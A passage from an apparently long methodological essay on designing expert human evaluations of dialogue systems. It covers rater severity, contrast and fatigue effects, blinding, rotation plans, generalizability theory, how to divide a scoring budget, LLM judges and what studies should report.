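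The measure is unsuitable for very small studies. If the first study finds no significant differences, it gives no ranking for a repeat to contradict, so any repeat counts as stable. With systems A and B compared on eight matched questions, the first study would find no significant difference about 77% of the time even if A were really half a point better. This problem is much smaller with 13 or 15 systems, some of them far apart in quality. Riley and colleagues point out that a stable ranking can also be wrong.

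Grouping by document, the equivalent of grouping by question, greatly increased stability for both languages and every number of documents. For German, it roughly doubled stability compared with no grouping. Balancing by system also helped a lot, but generally less. This suggests that most of the instability came from differences in translators' overall severity, and less from their reactions to particular documents.

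The results on workload were mixed. For German, studies were more stable when all translators did equal shares. For Chinese, they were more stable when a few translators did most of the work. Riley and colleagues explain this by how the translators agreed, measured by Kendall's tau between their rankings of the systems:

| | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings on a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
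| Rankings over all documents that both translators scored | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The Chinese translators disagreed more about single documents but reached very similar rankings over many. One translator scoring a large batch would get much the same result as another. Splitting the batch left each translator with fewer documents over which the disagreements could cancel. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement. This is more a judgement than a finding, since one result supports equal shares and one goes against them. Equal shares seem the safer choice for a panel of three or four experts, because they stop one person's taste from deciding the ranking.

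The team also tried rescaling each translator's scores by mean and standard deviation, as Ji and colleagues had done for crowdworkers. The gains were mostly modest in studies that already used grouping and equal workloads, and larger in those that did not. Rescaling can still help after grouping because these scores count errors. A strict translator finds more errors in every system's output, so the gaps between systems are wider in that translator's scores and affect the average more.

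### What carries over to dialogues

Grouping should help with dialogues for the same reason, since subtracting one scorer's scores from each other removes that scorer's severity whatever the scorer is reading. The size of the gain may be quite different, though. Riley and colleagues used experienced translators and caution that other tasks and less expert scorers may give other results. A study of two systems also has only one pair to rank, not 105, so it has fewer chances to rank a pair wrongly. And translations of one document have nearly the same content, while two dialogues can drift onto different topics, so an expert's strictness about a topic may affect only one of them.

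Later translation research has adopted the method. Song and colleagues used it in 2025 to compare scoring formats, and according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), showing one annotator several translations of the same text is common practice.

Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, used grouping for dialogues, though they did not compare grouping with the alternatives. They tested AMIE, a medical system from Google, on 100 scenarios. Actors playing the patients consulted AMIE by video, AMIE by text chat and a physician by video. Twenty other physicians evaluated the consultations, and the same evaluator scored all three for a scenario, in random order. On checklists written for each scenario, AMIE earned 83% of the points by video and 75% by text, and the physicians consulted by video earned 68%.

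The evaluators' severity therefore cannot explain the 15-point gap between AMIE and the physicians on video, but a shared preference for AMIE's style could explain part of it. The evaluators were also physicians scoring a rival to their own profession, which might have narrowed the gap.

### Contrast and fatigue

An expert who reads several answers to the same question may judge each one against the one before. According to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of research on practical medical exams, examiners who have just seen good performances give borderline candidates lower scores than examiners who have just seen poor ones. Examiners are generally unaware of this effect.

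This contrast effect can be large. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, report that it accounted for 24% of the variation in scores in earlier experiments, compared with 18% for examiners' severity. But they found no contrast effect in their own study of a real exam with 113 medical students. Examiners in that study also scored videos of student performances placed between the live ones, and a video's score did not depend on whether stronger or weaker performances had come before it. These examiners had prompts for each task, knew the correct diagnosis and had practised on videos some months earlier, which may have given them a firmer standard to judge against than the previous student's performance.

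*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found the opposite effect, assimilation, in which a score moves towards the previous one. Earlier essay studies, mostly with untrained raters, had found contrast.

With two systems, contrast exaggerates the gap between their scores but favours neither system. Suppose A's answer deserves a 4 and B's a 3, and contrast pushes the second score 0.2 points away from the first. If A comes first, B gets 2.8, and if B comes first, A gets 4.2. The gap is 1.2 points either way. Assimilation would shrink it. Someone who only wants to know which system is better can mostly ignore these effects, but they matter if the size of the lead has to justify a higher price.

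Scores can also drift during a session, as people tire or get used to the task. In Yeates and colleagues' exam, the same videos averaged 19.9 when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late, on a scale from 6 to 27. This difference equals about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If an expert scored all of A's dialogues before any of B's, a drift of this size would account for half of A's half-point lead. A standard correction would not work, because examiners in other exams became more lenient over time.

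In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 online workers rated five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Their scores for weak and strong items were closer together at the start of a sequence than at the end, perhaps because they were saving extreme scores for items they had not yet seen. Starting with very good and very bad practice dialogues should reduce this effect.

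Spacing apart answers to the same question, as the audiology study did, is a natural remedy for contrast effects, but it gives up some of the consistency that comes from seeing two answers together. In Song and colleagues' study, part of that benefit carried over to translations that annotators had not seen side by side. For those pairs, the share of common errors that annotators marked in both translations rose from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Agreement on translations shown together was highest for the shortest passages, so the benefit may be smaller for dialogues. Showing two short dialogues together seems reasonable when the criterion is a list of specific faults. Spacing is probably better for long dialogues, or for an overall impression such as empathy.

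Spacing doesn't reduce the amount scorers have to review. In Nagda and colleagues' study, the video consultations lasted about nine minutes each, and evaluators judged three per scenario. When a panel needs several sessions, each session should include the same number of dialogues from each system, so that scorers' fatigue affects all systems equally.

### Hiding which system wrote what

An expert who knows or guesses which system wrote a dialogue may let the system's reputation affect the score. Removing the names is the first step, but a fixed label is almost as bad, because a rater who has seen three poor answers from "System 2" will expect a fourth. *ArtSeek* (2025), which compared AI descriptions of paintings, changed which system was labelled A, B or C for every rater and every painting. A program calculated the order from the rater's code and the painting's code, so the team could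 later work out which system had each label.

Style can still reveal which system wrote an answer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were told to answer in one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text without lists or bold type.

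People notice habits too, though they don't study 10,000 examples of each model as that program did. Annotators for *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) saw four translations in shuffled columns and still sometimes recognised a source, for instance because it never translated foreign names. Grouping answers by question makes systems easier to recognise, because every expert sees every system repeatedly.

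Stronger blinding may change what a study measures. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its comparison of AMIE with physicians as double-blind, which was possible because all consultations took place by text chat. For video consultations, Nagda and colleagues asked the physicians to turn their cameras off, but voices and ways of speaking still differed. The researchers acknowledge that hiding the physicians' faces may have made it harder for them to build rapport.

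Researchers can check whether recognition affects the result. Feng and colleagues hid the names of four medical question-answering tools, made all answers look the same and left out citations for two-thirds of the physicians. About half of the physicians had an account with one of the tools, OpenEvidence, which also drew up and sent out the survey. Physicians without an account also preferred OpenEvidence on source quality, completeness, clinical utility and ease of checking, but by a smaller margin. Familiarity may have enlarged OpenEvidence's lead but cannot explain all of it. A small panel could instead guess the author of each dialogue after all the scoring is done. If the guesses are no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to have mattered.

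### A rotation for three systems and three scorers

A fixed plan can combine grouping, spacing and a balanced order. With three systems, A, B and C, and 18 test questions, each expert receives six questions at random and scores all three dialogues on each. The scoring takes place in three rounds:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Question 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
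| Round 1 | A | B | C | C | A | B |
| Round 2 | B | C | A | B | C | A |
| Round 3 | C | A | B | A | B | C |

The second expert uses the same plan for questions 7–12 and the third for questions 13–18. The columns are the six orders given earlier for balancing three systems. Every system appears twice in every round, so an expert who becomes stricter from round to round lowers all three averages equally. The organiser should shuffle the questions within each round and give each dialogue a new code, then shuffle again if two answers to the same question end up next to each other.

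Each expert reads 18 dialogues and can spread them over three sessions. If one expert drops out, the study loses six questions, but the other twelve remain matched. If each expert scored only one system, a dropout would remove all the scores for that system.

If two experts are to score each dialogue, whole questions can go to experts 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. *EvoCowork* (2026), a test of AI on office tasks, rotated its raters this way to audit its scoring, and the third rater settled any disagreement between the other two. When both experts score the same dialogues, shuffling them separately for each expert makes the average fairer but may make their agreement look worse. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* suggests that its annotators may have disagreed partly because each read the texts in a different order.

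### When rescaling does harm

Rescaling is a risky way to repair a bad assignment afterwards, because it is fair only when the experts have scored comparable material.

Suppose that every dialogue from system A deserves a 4 and every dialogue from system B a 3, and that two equally severe experts score four dialogues each. The first scores three from A and one from B, for an average of 3.75. The second scores one from A and three from B, for an average of 3.25. If we subtract each expert's average from their scores, A's scores average 0.375 and B's −0.375, so the true one-point gap shrinks to 0.75. If the first expert had scored only A and the second only B, the gap after subtraction would have been zero.

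Rescaling can still improve on the raw scores when experts differ a lot in severity, which fits Riley and colleagues' finding that it helped most in studies without grouping. A regression that estimates the systems' levels and the experts' severity together is better, because it compares experts on dialogues from the same system. The regression cannot help if each expert scored only one system.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate slight differences, because an expert whose questions all happened to produce similar dialogues will have a small standard deviation. In a small study, the standard deviation is very uncertain. With eight scores, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to twice the measured one.

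Shared dialogues are a safer basis for correcting severity. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* uses such data from a 2022 translation competition, in which several annotators scored the same texts from 0 to 100. A dialogue panel could use its practice scores for this if the experts give them before any discussion, but it would need more than a handful of dialogues. If the gap between two experts' scores varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 points from one dialogue to the next, an estimate of their difference in severity from five shared dialogues has a standard error of 0.31, which is too imprecise to correct a comparison decided by half a point.

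## Dividing a fixed budget between questions, repeats and scorers

An expert panel has limited hours, so having two experts read the same dialogue leaves less time for other questions. If each scorer gets every system's dialogue on a question, the remaining noise in the score difference between systems comes from system-by-question and system-by-scorer interactions, random variation in the generated dialogues, and residual error. The best way to divide the hours depends on which of these is largest.

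### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* splits the variation in scores into its sources, then uses the result to predict how precise other designs would be. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and language testers have long used it to study the effects of tasks and examiners on exam marks. In a matched comparison, the error variance of one system's average is

system-by-question variance / questions + system-by-scorer variance / scorers + leftover variance / scores.

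The divisors are the numbers of questions, scorers and scores for each system. If each system produces one dialogue per question, random variation in generating that dialogue belongs in the first term, because it affects everyone who scores the dialogue.

The gap between two systems contains the error of both, so its standard error is √(2 × error variance). Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks scored by language models, defines the minimum detectable difference as

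1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

A study would detect a true difference of this size only about half the time, whereas 80% power requires a difference of 2.8 standard errors.

Suppose the three variances are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.4. These values fit the table of eight questions if the same two experts scored all of it. Each entry averages two scores, so the variance of the differences between A and B should be 2 × (0.3 + 0.4/2) = 1.0, which matches the table. The 0.05 is left out because an expert's preference for A or B shifts all eight differences equally. The matched standard error of 0.354 therefore applies only to these two experts' scores. For experts in general, the standard error is √[2 × (0.3/8 + 0.05/2 + 0.4/16)] = 0.42.

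### Three ways to spend 48 scores

Here are three designs with 48 scores per system and the same invented variances:

| Design | Questions | Scorers | Dialogues to produce for two systems | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer does everything | 48 | 1 | 96 | 0.70 |
| Three scorers all score the same questions | 16 | 3 | 32 | 0.58 |
| Three scorers split the questions | 48 | 3 | 96 | 0.49 |

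When three scorers split the 48 questions evenly, each scores both systems on 16 of them. The error variance is 0.3/48 + 0.05/3 + 0.4/48 = 0.031, so the 95% margin of error for the difference between the systems is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.031) = 0.49.

With one scorer, more than three-quarters of the error variance comes from that person's own preferences between systems, which can't be detected from the data. Calculating the standard error from the 48 differences would give a minimum detectable difference of 0.33, less than half the true figure. Even with unlimited questions, the true figure would not fall below 0.62.

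Other variances can change the order:

| System-by-question variance | System-by-scorer variance | One scorer, 48 questions | Three scorers, same 16 questions | Three scorers, 48 questions split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

One scorer on 48 questions beats three scorers on the same 16 only if the system-by-scorer variance is less than a sixteenth of the system-by-question variance. Splitting the 48 questions among three scorers is never worse than either design, because it uses all the questions and all the scorers. The leftover variance does not affect this ranking, because every design divides it by 48.

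Splitting has two drawbacks. No dialogue gets more than one score, so the study cannot measure agreement unless the scorers also share some dialogues, such as a calibration set. It also requires three times as many dialogues as the shared design. If producing a dialogue is expensive, the best number of scores per dialogue, for a panel of fixed size, is about

√[(leftover variance / system-by-question variance) × (cost of a dialogue / cost of a score)].

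In the ABC-Eval study, a dialogue took about eight minutes to produce and 2.8 minutes to rate as a whole, a ratio of 2.86. With the invented variances, the formula gives √(1.33 × 2.86), or about two scorers per dialogue. One scorer is enough if producing a dialogue takes no longer than scoring it. Consultations with actors and physicians cost far more to produce, so it makes sense to use several scorers for each.

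### Three scorers are very few

These figures assume that we know the variances and that the errors are normally distributed, which makes them optimistic for a panel of three. If we know nothing about the variances in advance and the scorers split the questions, we can calculate A's lead for each scorer and treat the three leads as observations. The *t* multiplier is then 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the smallest significant lead rises from 0.49 points to 1.08.

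Dividing the same 48 questions among more people helps a great deal:

| Scorers | Questions each | With the normal multiplier | With the *t* multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The scoring itself takes no longer, but the organiser has to recruit and train more experts.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot to find out where the variance lies before choosing a design. For an expert panel, four people could score both systems on the same ten questions. Subtracting B's score from A's for each person and question gives 40 differences. With the invented variances, and apart from sampling error, the ten question averages would have a variance of 0.8, the four scorer averages would have a variance of 0.18, and the variance left after removing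 both patterns would be 0.8. Then

- leftover variance = 0.8/2 = 0.4;
- system-by-question variance = 0.8/2 − 0.4/4 = 0.3;
- system-by-scorer variance = 0.18/2 − 0.4/10 = 0.05.

But four scorers are too few to estimate the last figure precisely. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 1.2, which covers every row of the table of variances. The same problem appears in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, where three language models are the scorers and the estimated variance of their severity is 0.08, with an interval from 0.02 to 4.14. The expert pilot would also take 80 scores, when the main study needs only 96. A small panel would do better to take rough values from a similar study and choose a design that works across a range of them, such as splitting the questions.

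Researchers can leave out the system-by-scorer term if they want to know only what their particular scorers think. A hospital whose own safety committee must approve a chatbot could reasonably do so. Kishore calls such scorers fixed, and advises authors to state whether their claim is about fixed scorers or about the larger group from which the scorers were randomly sampled.

### One score per dialogue or several?

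Published advice seems contradictory on how many scores to collect per item. Riley and colleagues, who simulated many small studies from professional translators' scores, recommend one, but Müller and colleagues, who studied crowdworkers' ratings of film conversations, advise against single-annotator scores.

Riley and colleagues compared simulated studies that scored each document once with ones that scored half as many documents twice. They drew new documents for every study, because two double-scored studies of the same documents would share more scores by chance and look too stable. Scoring more documents once gave more stable rankings of the systems for both German and Chinese. Because these studies divided the documents among six or seven translators, the result supports splitting questions between scorers but is little evidence for or against using one scorer for everything.

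Müller and colleagues base their advice on the low reliability of one worker's rating of one dialogue. This low reliability matters when dialogue scores are used individually, such as to check an automatic judge or find dialogues that need repair. It matters much less for a system's average, because errors on 48 different dialogues partly cancel.

In the human study in *F-Actor* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue models, twelve computer science researchers each scored 20 dialogues from each of three sources, which took an average of 56 minutes. Three people scored every dialogue, so the 720 scores covered 80 dialogues per source. With one score per dialogue, they would have covered 240 per source. Three scores per dialogue were a reasonable choice because the purpose was to check an automatic judge, but covering more dialogues would have been better for ranking the three sources.

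*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also supports spreading the budget over more items. It uses dialogues labelled for emotion to test how well a few annotators' labels predict those of the rest of the panel. On one collection, the first extra label on an item reduced a measure of prediction error by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. In all 15 budget settings, spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

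Some research on machine-learning benchmarks recommends the opposite. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between a model that reproduces human labels and a slightly worse one, using data that included 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety. For every data set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to distinguish the models reliably on at least one measure. The smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the ConvAbuse data set needed 2,000 to 4,000 ratings, with 10 to 100 per item.

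The difference comes from what these studies measure. In *Forest vs Tree*, a good model matches the range of human opinion, which a single rating can't show. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of that work, Korn and Welty (2026) say that more items generally help more when the goal is to match the majority vote, while more raters help when the range of opinion matters. A study of average expert scores is closer to the majority-vote case. A study of how many clinicians would object to a reply needs many clinicians to rate each reply.

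When scorers split the work, the analysis should still account for who scored what. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* analyses social media comments rated in batches of 20, with the same raters scoring every comment in a batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500, depending on the measure.

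### Why more questions cannot replace a second scorer

Anand measured the system-by-scorer interaction using nine language models as judges. The study covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The questions came from three public benchmarks and one set that Anand constructed. The judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

Reliability here is the share of variation in the systems' average scores that comes from real differences between systems. More questions raise it, but with one judge it can never exceed

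system variance / (system variance + system-by-scorer variance),

because the number of questions does not affect either term. Anand calls this limit the ceiling.

| Questions from | Minimum detectable difference, 30 questions and one judge | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Current judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 |
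| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1 |

The detectable differences are for the nine-judge panel. The last column assumes 30 questions and three repeats of each judgement. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one and a second copy of a model already on the panel, so the columns for six current judges are a better guide to present practice. With current judges, one is enough on two of the four sets. On MT-Bench, the ceiling for a single judge is just under 0.80, so adding questions would never bring it to 0.80.

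Anand collected 60 improvements that published papers had reported on similar scales. The median was 0.28 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference Anand's design could detect with that benchmark's full 80 questions. Those 17 results may still be correct, because the 0.54 threshold comes from the nine-judge panel and applies to claims about automatic judges in general. A paper that claims only a higher score from one named judge has a lower threshold.

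Anand recommends adding judges before adding questions. With a budget of 120 judgements on MT-Bench, the best option Anand considered was to have four judges all score the same 30 questions. Splitting the questions between judges, which Anand did not consider, works even better if new questions and answers are cheap. Based on a calculation from the published variances, four judges who split 120 similar questions between them could detect a difference as small as about 0.32 points, compared with 0.39 if all four score the same 30.

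The scoring instructions mattered too. On matched material, Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1–10 scale and include reference answers for some questions. The ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. These features changed together, so it's unclear which one helped.

### Separate scores against side-by-side judgement

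Anand also had four automatic judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 questions, showing each pair in both orders. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems, for which the ceiling was 0.99, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.00. Without the oldest models, the ceiling was 0.95 to 0.97, depending on the order.

Anand concludes that asking which answer is better is far more reliable than asking how good each one is. These data do show an advantage, but it is smaller than it looks, because some of the ceilings for separate scores reached 0.92 or 0.93 with six current judges, and the side-by-side test used a different number of judges and fewer systems. Order also mattered a great deal, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

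One judge can miss small differences between systems even when the ceiling is close to 1. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, so judges could disagree noticeably and still rank most systems correctly. With 500 questions and one judge, the minimum detectable difference was 10.1 percentage points, larger than most of the published gaps that Anand collected. The published variances imply that one judge could not detect a difference of less than about 9 points even with unlimited questions, although Anand attributes the high minimum to the limited number of questions. Adding a second judge lowers the minimum for 500 questions to 7.5 points.

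### Do human experts disagree as much about systems?

The formula applies to any scorer, but the size of the system-by-scorer interaction has to come from data on people. Anand's appendix includes such data for the same news summaries that Narayanan studied. The interaction variance was 0.34 times the system variance for experts, 0.67 times for crowdworkers and 0.07 to 0.13 times for language models.

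For experts, this implies a ceiling of 1/1.34 = 0.75 with one scorer, 0.85 with two and 0.90 with three. A single expert is therefore a weak basis for ranking systems, however many texts they read. These figures are rough because they come from three people and one criterion in an old summarising task. They may also be too high because the experts' final scores were not independent.

Human scorers can be more consistent than language models. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two trained people and seven language models scored 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese, and the human scores were more reliable overall. The study measured differences between students rather than systems, and some of its models date from 2023. An expert panel should therefore not assume that its interaction is as small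 as the one between Anand's judges.

### Repeating dialogues

A study can repeat either the dialogue or the scoring. Having an expert score the same dialogue again reduces only the part of the leftover error that changes from day to day. In Anand's calculations, a single run of each judge was best at every budget. In Kishore's simulated example, running one model five times with the same prompt raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

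Generating a new dialogue from the same question is more useful, because it averages out luck in the system's replies. Suppose that 0.1 of the system-by-question variance of 0.3 is true interaction and 0.2 is luck. This is a plausible split, given that Bogavelli and colleagues found far more variation between attempts at the same scenario than from the interaction. With 48 scores per system from three scorers, the options compare as follows:

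| Design | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 48 questions, one dialogue each, one scorer per dialogue | 0.49 |
| 24 questions, two dialogues each, one scorer per dialogue | 0.51 |
| 16 questions, three dialogues each, one scorer per dialogue | 0.52 |
| 16 questions, one dialogue each, three scorers per dialogue | 0.58 |

New questions are best because they average out both luck and interaction. But if a panel has only 16 good questions, it loses little by repeating them. It should then give each scorer a different dialogue, since having three scorers rate the same dialogue doesn't average out the luck in the agent's answers. Wang's finding that chance in the answers often matters more than the choice of problems is consistent with this.

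Repeats are also the only way to find out how consistent a system is. If a chatbot misses a suicide warning in one conversation out of five, it takes several conversations on the same scenario before the problem is likely to appear. All the dialogues from one question still count as one observation.

Researchers should check that the repeated judgements are new. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeats were at first copies, because the service had stored the earlier responses and returned them. If this had not been corrected, the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

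### Choosing questions that separate the systems

Scoring a question on which every system gets a 5 takes an expert's time but doesn't help rank the systems. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tried to find more useful questions before any person had scored them. Some of their methods favoured questions where automatic scores varied between systems or where the systems' outputs differed most. Another used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

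In tests on past translation competitions, the best methods for choosing which outputs to score needed only about 70% as many human scores as random selection to produce equally accurate rankings. Choosing the most varied outputs worked best. The gains over random selection were small, though, and a dialogue study would first have to generate more dialogues than it scores.

Selecting the questions with the largest gaps can also exaggerate a lead. In the invented data, the four questions with the largest gaps in either direction are 1, 3, 4 and 5. A leads by an average of 0.88 points on these, instead of 0.5. Part of that increase is due to luck and would not recur with new dialogues and new scorers. The rest may be real but unrepresentative, since users also ask questions that both systems answer equally well.

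Anand's own question set has a similar limitation. It started with 71 candidates, many of them written to provoke different answers, for instance by including a false premise. One judge scored the answers of five systems, and Anand kept the 38 questions with the most variation between systems. That judge took no part in the main study, so its preferences could not decide both the questions and the result. The variance between systems was about ten times as large as on MT-Bench, but questions that separate systems also tend to rank them in different orders, and the system-by-question variance rose from 0.29 to 0.47.

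The safest way to select questions for an expert panel is to discard those that a pilot with other systems shows to be too easy or impossible. If the size of one system's lead over another matters, the study should also include a random sample of users' questions and report the result on that sample separately.

### Ten topics and twenty scorers

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) put most of their scoring budget into scorers. They compared five ways of giving a chatbot a chosen personality, such as being more outgoing or more anxious. For each method, two copies of the chatbot with different personalities discussed ten topics. The personalities and topics were the same for all five methods, which gave 50 matched dialogues.

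Fifty-nine crowdworkers supplied 984 evaluations, about 20 per dialogue. They judged which speaker showed more of a given trait and how natural the dialogue was. Individual workers agreed only moderately, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.49 for the trait and 0.45 for naturalness. Their averages were much more stable, with a *split-half reliability* of 0.90 for the trait and 0.94 for naturalness. This measure divides the scorers into two groups, correlates the groups' averages and corrects for the groups' smaller size.

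Another twenty workers would therefore give these 50 dialogues nearly the same scores, but we can't tell from this what the scores would be on ten other topics. With the invented variances, using ten questions and 20 scorers per dialogue takes 200 scores per system and gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.51 points. That difference is slightly worse than the one from 48 questions split among three scorers, which takes only 48 scores. If the 20 scorers split 200 questions instead, the minimum detectable difference would be 0.21 points.

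Some differences are clear even with ten topics. On a scale from 0 to 100, naturalness was 67.8 for the new method and 20.2 for one that directly alters the model's internal activity. Other differences are too small to show which method is better, such as naturalness of 67.8 against 66.2 for a third method, or trait recognition of 78.7% against 78.5%. Cho and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole dialogues, but with only ten dialogues per method the intervals are probably still too narrow.

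### What a study should report

Many papers leave out the information needed to judge their precision. Among 227 papers that compared systems with automatic judges, Anand found that 70% stated the number of questions, 46% gave any measure of uncertainty and 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation. A study with expert scorers should report:

- **Systems:** the exact model versions, prompts and settings, and the dates of the dialogues.
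- **Questions:** how many there were, where they came from, how the researchers selected them, and whether every system got the same ones.
- **Dialogues:** the number per question, their length, who or what played the user, and any that failed or that the researchers excluded.
- **Scorers:** their number, qualifications, training and ties to the developers, and what they knew about which system wrote what.
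- **Assignment:** how many dialogues each person scored from each system, how many people scored each dialogue, and in what order.
- **Criteria:** the full scoring guide, the weights, and which criterion the researchers chose in advance as the main one.
- **Agreement:** a named measure for each criterion, calculated before any discussion, for one scorer and for the average that the study uses.
- **Result:** each system's mean, the mean difference with its confidence interval, and the correlation between the systems' scores across questions.
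- **Scope of the interval:** the number of independent dialogue groups, and whether the interval allows for other questions, other scorers or both.
- **Planning:** the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and the power to detect it.
- **Tests:** every comparison that the researchers tested, including those without a significant result, and any correction for their number.
- **Data:** every individual score, with codes for the system, question, dialogue and scorer. Each scorer should keep the same anonymous code throughout, so that others can estimate the interactions and plan their own studies.
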